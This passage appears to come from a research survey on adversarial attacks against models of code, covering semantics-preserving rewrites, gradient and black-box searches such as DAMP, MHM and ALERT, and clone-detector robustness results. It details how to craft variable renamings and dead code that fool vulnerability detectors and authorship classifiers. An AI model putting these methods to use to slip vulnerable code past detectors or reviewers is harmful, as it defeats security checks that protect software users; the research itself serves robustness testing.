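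Xu and colleagues checked their 51 rules in a similar way. They compared the original and heavily rewritten versions of 383 Java programs and 782 C programs on 5,282 inputs in total, fewer than five per program on average, and found no differences. They kept only inputs on which the original finished normally, so the comparison provides little evidence about errors and crashes. The Java methods in BigCloneBench, their third dataset, lack the surrounding code needed to run them, so they could only confirm that the rewritten methods were still valid Java.

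Researchers can also inspect the edited programs by hand. *NatGVD* (2025), which presents an attack on vulnerability detectors, reports that every rewritten C file compiled and that two of its authors found no change of behaviour in a random sample of 100 files. If the rewriting had changed the behaviour of 1% of files, the chance that a random sample of 100 would include none of them would still be more than a third.

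### Transformations written by a language model

Auto-SPT, the system of Hooda and colleagues, relies on tests more heavily because a language model invents the transformations. The researchers show Gemini 2.5 Pro five Python programs and ask for a transformation that would work on all five and differs from those already on the list. They then generate 20 candidate implementations and score each on 1,000 programs that have unit tests:

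```
R(T) = average over programs x of  A(x, T(x)) · L(x, T(x))
```

T(x) is the rewritten program. A is 1 if T(x) passes the unit tests and 0 otherwise, and L is the distance between T(x) and the original, measured by a clone detector. Auto-SPT keeps the candidate with the highest score.

This score rewards strong edits as well as correct ones. A candidate that never breaks a program and moves programs an average distance of 0.3 scores 0.3. One that breaks half the programs but moves the rest a distance of 0.9 scores 0.45, so Auto-SPT would choose it. That does little harm within Auto-SPT, which runs the unit tests on each rewritten program and discards those that fail. But anyone who applied the chosen transformation to code without tests would not have this safeguard.

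The published results do not show how often this happens. One transformation succeeded on 840 of the 1,000 programs, but the results don't show whether the other 160 came out broken or unchanged. By the same measure, the generated version of variable renaming succeeded on 760 programs and an earlier handwritten version on 989. The generated version did better at turning `for` loops into `while` loops, succeeding on 706 programs compared with 621 for the handwritten version.

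*Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) applies a stricter standard and discards a generated transformation if it changes the behaviour of even one validation program. Generated transformations clearly need some such filter. *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (2026) examined 72 model-written rewrite rules. Half failed to produce the expected syntax tree, and only one of those 36 was still semantically equivalent.

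### Audits of published tools

Handwritten transformations are not necessarily safer. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) tried to reuse transformations that other researchers had described as semantics-preserving. They found 94 in 28 publications, 19 of which shared their code. Four of those 19 publications offered several transformations for C or C++, giving 39 that could be applied to Devign, a collection of C functions for testing vulnerability detectors. They inspected up to 20 rewritten functions per transformation and rejected 23 of the 39 transformations because at least one function behaved differently after the rewrite.

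One of the faulty transformations moved a variable's declaration into a loop. In simplified form:

```c
/* before */
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) total += x[i];
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) total += y[i];

/* after */
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += x[i];
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) total += y[i];   /* i no longer exists here */
```

Another renamed variables without allowing for functions that contain assembly code.

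The 59% failure rate is the share of transformations rejected for producing at least one bad result, not the share of rewritten programs that were wrong. Some of the 23 rejected transformations may also have worked on the data they were written for. The 16 that passed are not certain to be safe, since a transformation that breaks one function in ten has about a 12% chance of producing 20 correct results in a row. The audit makes it hard to trust older robustness results unless the researchers checked their rewritten programs, because a model may have been right to change its answer.

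An edit made with an established refactoring tool can still change a program's meaning. These tools are supposed to restructure code without changing its behaviour, but according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (2025), most check only some of the necessary conditions. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) gives an example from IntelliJ IDEA, a popular Java development environment. The original code read `x[0]` only if a condition held. When IntelliJ moved the code into a new method, it passed `x[0]` as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before the call, so the program now read `x[0]` every time and crashed when the array was empty. Even experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand the problem from the first bug report.

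Two audits of Rope, a refactoring tool for Python, give some idea of how often this happens. Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Bugs in the Shadows*, applied it 1,152 times to a text-processing library and found new type errors in 480 cases, but 316 of these came from deliberately renaming fields and methods to Python's reserved words. In a more realistic case, Rope renamed `__lt__`, the method Python calls to evaluate `<`, which broke comparisons between the objects.

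Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, then had an experienced Python developer check 217 of the edits that had seemed to succeed. The developer judged that 64 of them changed the program's behaviour. Of these, 52 came from a single refactoring, which replaces calls to a method with its body and deletes the method. In one case, the deleted method had converted strings to a special type before storing them in a list. The edited program still ran without errors, but stored ordinary strings. The 64 cases came from 13 distinct bugs, and Rope's maintainers accepted 12 of them. The 29% rate comes from one small library and one judge, so it is not a general estimate.

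The developer saw only the changed lines, which affects which edits are judged safe. Given the same lines, GPT-5.2 Thinking flagged all 64 edits the developer had flagged, plus another 133 the developer considered safe. Many of the reasons it gave concerned code outside those lines, such as a subclass that might override a newly added method. Whether such an edit is safe depends on which other code the tester counts as part of the program.

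### When the right answer changes anyway

An edit can preserve a program's behaviour perfectly and still change the correct answer, because many tasks ask about something else. Consider a model that suggests names for functions:

```python
def area(width, height):
    return width * height
```

Suppose a function multiplies `width` by `height`, and a model is asked to name it. Renaming the parameters to `price` and `quantity` changes no result for callers that pass arguments by position, but it makes `total_cost` a better name than `area`, so a model that changes its suggestion to match is not making a mistake. Meaningless parameter names remove the only clue to what the multiplication is for, so a lower score on that version partly reflects missing information.

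Authorship depends on form even more. Changing someone's loops and variable names doesn't change who wrote the original, but it removes evidence a model could use to recognise them. It may also add evidence of someone else. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that programs rewritten by GPT-4 may reflect GPT-4's own style. Such a test is reasonable for finding out whether a programmer can hide their identity, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the model misunderstood the code. For readability, the label itself should change, because a condition wrapped in `not not` is harder to read and should get a lower score.

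A tree edit can also change a program's meaning without changing the correct label. Asgari and colleagues cite work on predicting variable types that allows edits replacing one integer constant with another. Such an edit changes what the program computes, but the variable's type, which is the label, stays the same.

Vulnerability detection and bug repair fall in between, because the edit has to preserve the fault. Hort and colleagues' list includes switching to a larger data type and adding checks on a function's inputs. A larger type can remove an integer overflow and an added check can block a malicious input, so either edit could make a vulnerable function safe. Tests that never trigger the fault would not reveal the change.

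The table lists suitable edits for common tasks, assuming their side conditions hold. It does not cover whether the edited code looks natural. Edits to ordinary sentences need looser standards because equivalence between sentences is less exact than between programs.

| Task | Suitable edits | Edits that can change the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | Any that preserve behaviour | None, if "clone" means the same behaviour |
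| Predicting output | Any that preserve behaviour | Added print statements |
| Vulnerability detection | Those that preserve behaviour even on malicious inputs | Larger number types, added input checks |
| Bug repair | Those that preserve the bug and leave the tests alone | Any that fix or hide the bug |
| Type prediction | Those that preserve types, even if values change | Replacing an integer with a decimal number |
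| Naming or summarising functions | Changes of structure, added logging, close synonyms | Names that suggest another purpose or none |
| Identifying the author | Only those that leave the author's style intact | Changes to names, layout or preferred constructs |
| Rating readability | Very few | Most changes to names, layout or structure |

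## Searching for the edit that changes the model's answer

The example function `f` has about eight million versions but only eight structures, because most of the variation comes from the names. A search can therefore try each structure in turn and use a faster method to choose the names.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues divide the work in this way. To attack a model on a program x with k edits, they use roughly this procedure:

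```
worst = x
for each sequence of k rules:
    sketch    = x rewritten by those rules, with holes for the names
    candidate = sketch, with names chosen to raise the model's loss
    if loss(candidate) > loss(worst):
        worst = candidate
```

The loop over rules is plain enumeration. The difficult step is choosing the names.

### Choosing a name with gradients

Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted their method for filling holes from DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), which Noam Yefet, Uri Alon and Eran Yahav present in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. DAMP keeps a neural network's weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the input, whereas training uses them to adjust the weights.

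A name is not a quantity that can change by a small amount. The network normally stores it as a row number in a table of vectors, and the gradient with respect to a row number is zero almost everywhere. DAMP therefore writes the name as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every name in the vocabulary: 1 for the current name and 0 for all the others. Multiplying this vector by the table picks out the same row as before, but the loss now has a useful gradient. To push the model away from the correct answer y, DAMP computes

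```
v' = v + η · (gradient of the loss on (x, y) with respect to v)
```

Here v is the one-hot vector and η is the step size. The result no longer represents a single name, so DAMP picks the name with the largest entry. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer subtracts the gradient of the loss for that answer instead.

One gradient calculation gives a score to every name in the vocabulary. The score is the dot product of the name's vector with the gradient at the point where that vector enters the network. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers and that the gradient for `a` in `f` is (2, −1):

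| Name | Vector | Score | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a` (current) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| `total` | (0, 2) | −2 | −3 |
| `index` | (2, 0) | 4 | +3 |
| `callback` | (3, 1) | 5 | +4 |

With η = 1, the entry for `a` becomes 2 and the entry for `callback` becomes 5, so DAMP picks `callback`. With η = 0.1, the entries become 1.1 and 0.5, and DAMP does not change the name, so the step has to be fairly large.

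The predictions assume that the loss changes linearly between two vectors, which may be far from true. DAMP therefore runs the model on the renamed program to check whether the answer has changed. If it hasn't, DAMP can take another step from the new name, and it can follow several high-scoring names at once. In the tests on code2vec, a predecessor of code2seq, it followed the best two names for two steps, which allows at most six new names for a variable.

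When a variable occurs several times, Ramakrishnan and colleagues average the gradients over its occurrences and choose one name for all of them. DAMP also checks that the new name does not clash with an existing variable.

The same method works for dead code. DAMP adds an unused variable with a random name to the end of a method, then searches for a more damaging name. In one example, code2vec correctly named a sorting method `sort`, with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`, and adding the line `int upperhexdigits;` to the original changed it to `escape`. Both wrong predictions had a probability of more than 99.9%.

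Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph neural networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which choose the right variable for a blank in C# code. Each attack renamed a variable that was neither the correct choice nor the wrong one the attacker wanted. The table shows how often the attacks caused any wrong answer, as a percentage of the inputs that the model originally got right. The random searches had the same number of tries as the attacks.

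| Model | Edit | DAMP | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Rename one variable | 94.0 | 65.9 |
| code2vec | Add one unused variable | 78.2 | 45.1 |
| GGNN | Rename one variable | 42.0 | 3.8 |
| GNN-FiLM | Rename one variable | 16.5 | 4.4 |

The graph networks look much more robust, but they choose among only two to five variables, whereas code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names and so has many more possible wrong answers.

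Forcing a particular answer is harder. By renaming a variable, DAMP made code2vec predict `mergeFrom` 89.6% of the time, but `clear` only 17.2% of the time. On four of the ten target names, DAMP did worse than a much simpler method that didn't use the model and chose variable names that, in the training data, occurred mostly in methods with the target name. The simpler method's success suggests that code2vec had learned to associate certain variable names with certain answers, almost regardless of the rest of the code.

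### Adding structural edits

Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined this way of choosing names with their eight rules. They tested code2seq and a simpler network, seq2seq, which reads a method as a sequence of word pieces. On a set of Java methods, the two had F1 scores of 41.4 and 37.8 before any edits. The table shows how many points each rule cost when used alone, first with random names or strings in the holes and then with gradient-chosen ones:

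| Edit | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
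| Unroll a `while` loop once | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrap the body in `try`/`catch` | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |

Unrolling a loop leaves no hole to fill, so the random and gradient searches make the same edit. Under the `try`/`catch` rule, the two edits differ only in the name of the variable that holds the error, but code2seq lost 1.4 points with one and 7.8 with the other.

Letting the search choose among the rules also increases the loss. When it could use whichever of the eight rules did the most damage to each method, code2seq lost 11.9 points even with random names. No single rule with random names had caused a loss of more than 3.8 points. Different methods are evidently vulnerable to different edits, so the average loss from each rule is a poor guide to what an attacker with a choice of rules could do.

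Longer sequences lowered the scores further:

| Search | seq2seq F1 | code2seq F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| One edit, random names | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| One edit, gradient-chosen names | 23.3 | 24.6 |
| Five edits, random names | 18.8 | 24.4 |
| Five edits, gradient-chosen names | 11.5 | 15.5 |

For code2seq, one edit with a well-chosen name did about as much damage as five with random names. However, the five-edit searches tried only ten randomly selected sequences out of 32,768. Producing and evaluating ten versions of each of 20,000 test methods took a little over three hours for code2seq, and at that rate, trying every sequence would take more than a year.

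### Choosing where to edit

Ramakrishnan and colleagues apply their rules at randomly chosen sites. Their print rule, for example, adds a statement at either the start or the end of a method. Srikant and colleagues use the search to choose the sites too. In their opening example, an earlier search had picked the new name `virtualname`, which had no effect when given to a randomly selected variable. The same name changed the model's answer when the variable was also chosen deliberately.

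They write the edited program as

```
x' = (1 − z) · x + z · u
```

The program x is a list of tokens, each written as a one-hot vector. For each position, z is 1 if the token should change and 0 if it should stay, and u holds the replacement. The budget k limits the sum of the entries of z.

Choosing the best z and u directly would mean trying an enormous number of combinations, so Srikant and colleagues let both take fractional values. If z is 0.3 at some position, the model receives a mixture of 70% of the old token and 30% of the new one. This mixture can't be written as code, but the network can still calculate a loss for it, so the search can take gradient steps. After each step, the search moves z and u back within the budget and the permitted range. At the end, it draws an actual program using the fractions as probabilities.

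The search can update z and u together, or alternate between improving the sites and the replacements. Srikant and colleagues found that the loss changed abruptly from point to point, which makes gradients unreliable. They smoothed the loss by averaging it over ten slightly different copies of u.

They tested these searches on a seq2seq model with 2,800 Python functions that it had named perfectly. The table gives the percentage of words in the names that the model then got wrong:

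| Search | One site | Five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Random sites and replacements | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random sites, gradient-chosen replacements | 19.87 | 37.50 |
| Both together | 23.32 | 41.95 |
| Alternating | 23.16 | 43.53 |
| Both together, with smoothing | 23.95 | 48.70 |
| Alternating, with smoothing | 30.25 | 51.68 |

With one site, choosing the location raised the success rate by only about three percentage points, and smoothing the alternating search added another seven. The 52% improvement that Srikant and colleagues report is the relative increase from 19.87% to 30.25%, so it reflects both changes. Allowing more sites raised the success rate further, with diminishing returns, to about 60% at twenty sites.

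Random edits can change a model's answers, despite the zeros reported for them here. In the DAMP experiments, where the search had several tries at each program, random renaming changed two thirds of code2vec's answers.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers has no gradients. Some models, such as those built from decision trees, have no useful gradients at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, use the model's confidence instead. Their method, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), picks a random variable or function that the program defines and proposes a random new name for it. It accepts the change with probability

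```
min(1, (1 − new confidence) / (1 − old confidence))
```

where confidence is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If a renaming lowers this from 0.90 to 0.80, the ratio is 2 and MHM always accepts. If the confidence rises to 0.95, the ratio is 0.5 and MHM accepts half the time. Accepting some unhelpful changes lets the search escape from a set of names that no single renaming improves.

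Zhang, Li and colleagues tested MHM on models that read a C or C++ program and identify which of 104 programming exercises it solves. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of programs against an LSTM, which reads tokens in order, and on 92.1% against ASTNN, which reads the syntax tree. ASTNN was more accurate on unedited programs (98.2% versus 92.9%), but neither its accuracy nor its use of the tree protected it from renaming. In one case, MHM changed the name `sushu`, which is Chinese for "prime number" in Latin letters and was a strong clue to the exercise, to `maxindex`.

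They also tried an attack designed for English sentences, which replaces words while ignoring C's grammar. It fooled the LSTM on 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of the successful examples were valid code, so it fooled the model with valid code on just 10.3% of programs. All of MHM's examples compiled and gave the same outputs as the original programs on the test cases. Some of the same researchers later extended this work into CARROT, a general framework for attacking models of code, measuring their robustness and retraining them.

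MHM does not change the program's structure. Quiring, Maier and Rieck searched over structural rewrites to hide a program's author from a classifier in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019). They used 36 transformations of C++ code, such as converting loops, moving a block of code into a new function and replacing one way of printing with another. A search that kept only helpful edits would often have got stuck, because a single rewrite may not change the classifier's score.

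One study used Monte Carlo tree search, best known from the Go program AlphaGo. The search tree starts from the original program, and each branch is a rewrite. In each round, the search selects a version that has scored well or been explored little, tries several sequences of up to five further rewrites, and records the resulting scores at every earlier version on the path. After a set number of rounds, it applies whichever first rewrite has the best average score and starts again from the new program. A rewrite that has no effect alone can therefore score well if the rewrites after it do.

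The test ran two attribution systems, one based on decision trees and the other on an LSTM, on programs by 204 entrants in a Google programming contest. Both identified the author at least 88% of the time on the original programs and about 1% of the time after the attack. Most successful attacks changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. The search also imitated a chosen programmer in 77% to 81% of attempts when it had two other files by that person.

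Every rewritten program produced the same output as the original on the contest's test inputs. However, one transformation replaces a C++ string with an array of 1,000 characters, which can't hold a longer input. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that this replacement is not strictly equivalent. Some of their edits therefore preserve the program's behavior only for inputs like those in the contest.

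### Do the edited programs look natural?

A common objection to these attacks is that they produce code nobody would write. DAMP renamed one variable `scsqbhj`, and MHM changed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in a function that checks whether a buffer is empty. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone trying to slip vulnerable code past both a detector and a human reviewer needs plausible names. A tester who wants to know whether a model depends on names can learn something from implausible ones, though the failure rate may differ from the rate on ordinary code.

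In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) responded with ALERT, which limits the search to names that fit the context. ALERT hides the pieces of a variable's name and has a language model trained on code predict replacements. From 60 candidates for each occurrence, it keeps the 30 whose vectors in context are closest to the original's. For `buffer`, it found `queue`, which also changed the tested model's answer.

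ALERT first estimates how important each variable is by replacing its occurrences with an "unknown" marker and adding up the drops in the model's confidence. Starting with the most important variable, it tries every candidate name and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. If the model still answers correctly after the last variable has been renamed, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of different sets of renamings, makes random changes and keeps the sets that lower confidence most.

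To check whether the new names looked natural, Yang and colleagues showed four programmers 100 short C functions. The programmers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning". ALERT's names averaged 3.95. MHM's averaged 1.86 in the results section, but 2.18 in the introduction. When MHM was restricted to ALERT's candidate names, its ratings were only slightly lower than ALERT's, so the improvement came from the candidate names rather than the search.

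The programmers who gave these ratings saw the changed names highlighted next to the original code, so the study did not test whether a reviewer would notice anything odd in the edited version alone. Quiring and colleagues tested this by telling 15 people that three of six programs had been modified and asking them to identify which. The participants classified the programs correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 90 judgements are too few to rule out either pure guessing or a modest ability to spot the changes.

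ALERT was also the more effective search when both methods used the same natural names. The table shows success rates, in percent, against two pretrained models of code that Yang and colleagues had adapted to each task:

| Task | CodeBERT, MHM | CodeBERT, ALERT | GraphCodeBERT, MHM | GraphCodeBERT, ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | 35.66 | 53.62 | 55.17 | 76.95 |
| Clone detection | 20.05 | 27.79 | 3.42 | 7.96 |
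| Authorship attribution | 19.27 | 35.78 | 32.11 | 61.47 |

The comparison does not show how much success the attacker gives up by using natural names, because Yang and colleagues did not measure MHM's success with its usual names. The high rates for vulnerability prediction also need some caution, because both models were right on only about 64% of the unedited functions and many of their correct answers may have been only narrowly correct. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) later found an average success rate of only 20.32% for ALERT across three tasks. It describes a trade-off between natural edits and effective ones, and suggests choosing which names to change first by the type of statement they occur in.

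Another attack from 2023, GraphCodeAttack, changes the structure of the code. It looks for patterns in syntax trees that tend to influence a model's decisions, then inserts matching code that never runs. A separate language model fills in the details of each pattern. According to *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a review of the field, the attack succeeded 84.1% of the time on average against CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on the same three kinds of task, more often than ALERT or CARROT. Inserting whole statements gives the search more freedom than choosing plausible names, but it leaves dead code that a reviewer or a compiler might flag.

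### From older classifiers to current language models

These attacks targeted small networks that named or classified short pieces of code. Their success rates are now mainly of historical interest because they do not carry over to current language models. The search methods could still be useful, but they need different feedback.

DAMP and its successors need the model's weights, so they can work directly only on open-weight models. MHM and ALERT need the model's confidence in the correct answer, but a model that writes code can solve a task in many ways, so there is no single answer whose probability the search could track. The search could instead run the model repeatedly and count how often its code passes the tests, but estimating a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs. ALERT's genetic algorithm creates 64 candidates per round, so one round on one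 program would take about 6,400 runs. That might be practical for short functions, but hardly for an agent that spends an hour on each bug.

Recent tests of language models have mostly avoided this kind of search. Aditi and Li and colleagues apply fixed rules, and Mahmud and colleagues draw versions at random. Auto-SPT, from 2025, does use feedback from a clone detector, but to choose which transformations to keep, not which version of a program to show the model. The losses in these studies are therefore more comparable to those in the random columns of the tables above than to those in the gradient columns. A targeted search might find much larger losses, but the older experiments cannot show how much larger.

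To query the target model less, a tester can search on a model they control and then try the resulting programs on the target. In a test of impersonation, Quiring and colleagues found that 79% of the programs that fooled a substitute model also fooled the original, but both models used the same attribution method and differed only in their training files. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that edits transferred between different models trained on the same data, such as GNN-FiLM and GGNN. Most edits also failed on other programs, although adding `int introsorter = 0;` made code2vec predict `sort` for several unrelated methods.

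### What a failed search shows

A search that finds no damaging edit may have missed one, and weak searches miss many. Yefet and colleagues define a model's "robustness" as the share of inputs on which an attack fails. For code2vec with a single renamed variable, robustness was 53.5% when names were chosen from training-data statistics, 34.1% with random names and 6.0% with DAMP. The model and the permitted edits were the same each time, yet the first method gave a robustness figure about nine times as high as DAMP did.

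On authorship attribution with GraphCodeBERT, ALERT first ran a greedy search, which failed on 53.2% of programs. Its genetic algorithm then searched the same candidate names and found a set that changed the model's answer for more than a quarter of those programs.

If results level off as a search runs longer, that provides some reassurance, but only about that kind of search. Ramakrishnan and colleagues increased the number of five-edit sequences from 10 to 50 on one of their robustly trained models, and its F1 score fell from 29.7 to 27.4, with most of the drop coming early. But 50 sequences are less than 0.2% of all possible five-edit sequences, and each used a single gradient step to fill its holes. A better way of choosing names might have lowered the score further.

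Gradients are no help at all if the loss stays flat until several edits are in place, as in the PSPACE-hardness proof.

Failed searches are more useful for comparing models if the search works equally well on each, which is hard to ensure. Yefet and colleagues gave DAMP three steps against GGNN but ten against GNN-FiLM, because DAMP needed more steps on GNN-FiLM to come close to its success on the other models. With three steps for both, GNN-FiLM would probably have looked even more robust than it did.

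## Code classifiers and detectors tested on rewritten programs

Clone detectors, which judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing, help developers find duplicated code and carry a bug fix from one copy to the others. Copies that differ only in layout or names are easy to spot. Semantic clones, which share their behaviour but not their form, are harder. For numbers, this function is a semantic clone of the example function `f`:

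```python
def g(x, y):
    return y + (x if x > 0 else 0)
```

Because the right answer depends only on behaviour, any semantics-preserving edit makes a fair test.

### Fourteen clone detectors

Xu and colleagues used their 51 SCT rules to test 14 detectors, ten of which learn from labelled pairs of programs. Of these ten, Toma, CC2Vec, CodeBERT and a Mamba-based detector take tokens as input, while ASTNN, xASTNN, DSFM and MRT-OAST take syntax trees. FA-AST and GraphCodeBERT use graphs. FA-AST adds control and data flow to a syntax tree, and GraphCodeBERT adds data flow to tokens. The other four detectors are general models that receive only an instruction to determine whether two programs perform a similar task.

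The pairs come from three datasets. BigCloneBench contains Java methods from real projects, Google Code Jam contains Java solutions to contest problems, and OJClone contains C solutions to programming exercises. In the last two, programs count as clones if they solve the same problem.

The researchers rewrote only the second program of each pair and left the training data unchanged. They used 11 rules covering all the code levels and kinds of edit in a lighter condition, and all 51 rules in a heavier one. SCT does not search for damaging versions, so the results do not show the worst case.

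The table gives F1 scores, in percent, before and after the 51-rule rewriting. F1 combines precision, the share of reported clones that are real, with recall, the share of real clones that the detector finds. MRT-OAST has no result on the rewritten OJClone programs because its code for reading C is not public.

| Detector | Reads | BigCloneBench | Google Code Jam | OJClone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
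| Toma | tokens | 94.2 → 0.1 | 55.5 → 3.4 | 42.6 → 7.3 |
| CC2Vec | tokens | 92.4 → 50.7 | 88.0 → 2.2 | 92.1 → 68.4 |
| CodeBERT | tokens | 94.0 → 78.5 | 94.1 → 19.9 | 99.7 → 52.9 |
| Mamba | tokens | 93.7 → 78.1 | 95.6 → 7.5 | 98.5 → 35.3 |
| ASTNN | tree | 95.9 → 88.6 | 93.0 → 28.8 | 97.2 → 73.8 |
| xASTNN | tree | 96.6 → 88.6 | 92.9 → 15.7 | 99.3 → 90.4 |
| DSFM | tree | 96.5 → 53.5 | 97.3 → 7.6 | 99.6 → 84.7 |
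| MRT-OAST | tree | 76.7 → 38.6 | 100.0 → 14.6 | 99.7 → n/a |
| FA-AST | graph | 91.7 → 83.5 | 99.0 → 43.5 | 94.6 → 77.5 |
| GraphCodeBERT | graph | 94.5 → 83.4 | 94.8 → 11.8 | 99.3 → 64.9 |

Of the 25 combinations of detector and dataset that score above 90% on the original programs and were also tested on rewritten versions, 21 lose at least 10 points on the rewritten programs. On Google Code Jam, CodeBERT drops from 94.06% to 19.89%, which is typical of that dataset. The losses vary little with the random seed.

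Two of the four exceptions, ASTNN and xASTNN on BigCloneBench, are only apparent. They lose just seven or eight points, but after the rewriting they label almost 99% of the non-clone pairs as clones. The published error rates imply that about 80% of the pairs in their test set are clones, so a program that labeled every pair a clone would also score about 88.6%.

Scores on the original code are also a poor guide to which detector will do better on rewritten code. On the same OJClone pairs, CodeBERT leads xASTNN by half a point or less before the rewriting and trails it by 37 points afterward.

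### Detectors that only receive a prompt

The four general models were tested on their own sets of pairs, so their scores are only roughly comparable with those above. Jev returns a numerical score, and Xu and colleagues count 0.5 or higher as "clone". The others output yes or no.

| Model | BigCloneBench | Google Code Jam | OJClone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.2 → 47.9 | 83.7 → 68.3 | 85.9 → 83.0 |
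| GPT-OSS-20B | 40.6 → 40.9 | 99.2 → 73.2 | 93.9 → 91.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.7 → 14.8 | 98.5 → 57.6 | 96.5 → 82.6 |
| Jev | 39.7 → 38.4 | 99.8 → 91.4 | 93.6 → 92.5 |

On Google Code Jam, all four lose less than any of the ten trained detectors. DeepSeek's loss there comes entirely from missed clones, with recall falling from 97.0% to 40.4% while precision stays at 100%. More rewriting also increases GPT-OSS's loss, from 2.2 points under the 11 rules to 27.2 under all 51, averaged over three seeds.

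The low scores on BigCloneBench may reflect flaws in the dataset more than weaknesses in the models. Its human judges marked whether each method performed some task, such as copying a file, even if that was a small part of what the method did. The dataset then paired the marked methods as clones, although the judges had never compared them. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, checked a sample of 406 pairs from the group with the least similar code and estimate that 93.9% of the "clones" in that group do not do the same thing overall. A model that correctly answers "no" to such a pair is marked wrong. A trained detector can instead learn patterns specific to the dataset. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul cite earlier work in which a simple linear model did well on BigCloneBench just by matching identifier names.

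A model's score can also stay nearly the same while its individual answers change. GPT-OSS gains 0.3 points on BigCloneBench, but 3.5% of its answers change from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right.

### Which edits do the damage

Reordering code changes the trained detectors' F1 by less than one point in 27 of 29 evaluations, even though it alters about 90% of the programs in Google Code Jam. Redundant code and replacements do more harm than reordering in every evaluation. On Google Code Jam, CodeBERT's F1 drops by 0.1 points with reordering, 29.0 with replacements and 74.3 with redundant code.

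More edits do not always mean a larger loss. Xu and colleagues applied some rules four times at each original site. On Google Code Jam, inserting a small unused computation (`int t=0; t++;`) and inserting a branch that never runs (`if(false){int t=0;}`) both produced about 118 edits per program and made the code more than four times as long. The median loss was 70.3 points for the computation and 48.4 for the branch. On OJClone, adding neutral terms to constants, as in `(5+0)`, made about 45 edits per program and led to a loss of 4.0 points. Negating constants, as in `!false` for `true`, made 36 edits per program and led to a loss of 6.9 points.

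The choice between two ways of making the same change can affect which examples a model gets wrong. In one test, the researchers converted the same `for` loops to either `while` or `do-while` loops, with equal numbers of edits. CodeBERT lost 0.9 points with one conversion and 1.1 with the other. Of the pairs that at least one conversion made it get wrong, only 38% went wrong under both, so testing just one conversion would have missed many of the failures. ASTNN, by contrast, lost 69.8 points under each conversion and failed on exactly the same pairs.

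### Lost separation and misplaced thresholds

Most of these detectors compute a score for each pair and report a clone if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. F1 can therefore fall for two quite different reasons, as this invented example with three clone pairs and three other pairs illustrates:

| | Scores of clones | Scores of non-clones | F1 at threshold 0.5 | AUC | Best F1 at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
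| Original code | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewriting lowers all scores | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewriting mixes the scores | 0.45, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen clone scores higher than a randomly chosen non-clone, so 0.5 is no better than chance. If rewriting only lowers the scores, the detector misses every clone, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 fixes this completely. If rewriting mixes the scores of clones and non-clones, no threshold separates them, and the best remaining option is to label every pair a clone.

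On Google Code Jam, most of the trained detectors resemble the third row. Xu and colleagues had scores for eight of them, and the AUC of seven fell from at least 96% to between 37% and 57%. Even with the best threshold, which can only be found using the correct answers, these seven reach an F1 of 33% to 35% after the rewriting. That is little better than the roughly 33% they would get by calling every pair a clone, since about a fifth of the pairs are clones.

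ASTNN on OJClone is closer to the second row. Its AUC remains at 98.1% after the rewriting while its F1 falls from 97.2% to 73.8%, but even the best new threshold raises F1 only to 76.9%. This is probably because only about one in fifteen OJClone pairs is a clone, so even a small share of non-clones scoring too high produces many false alarms.

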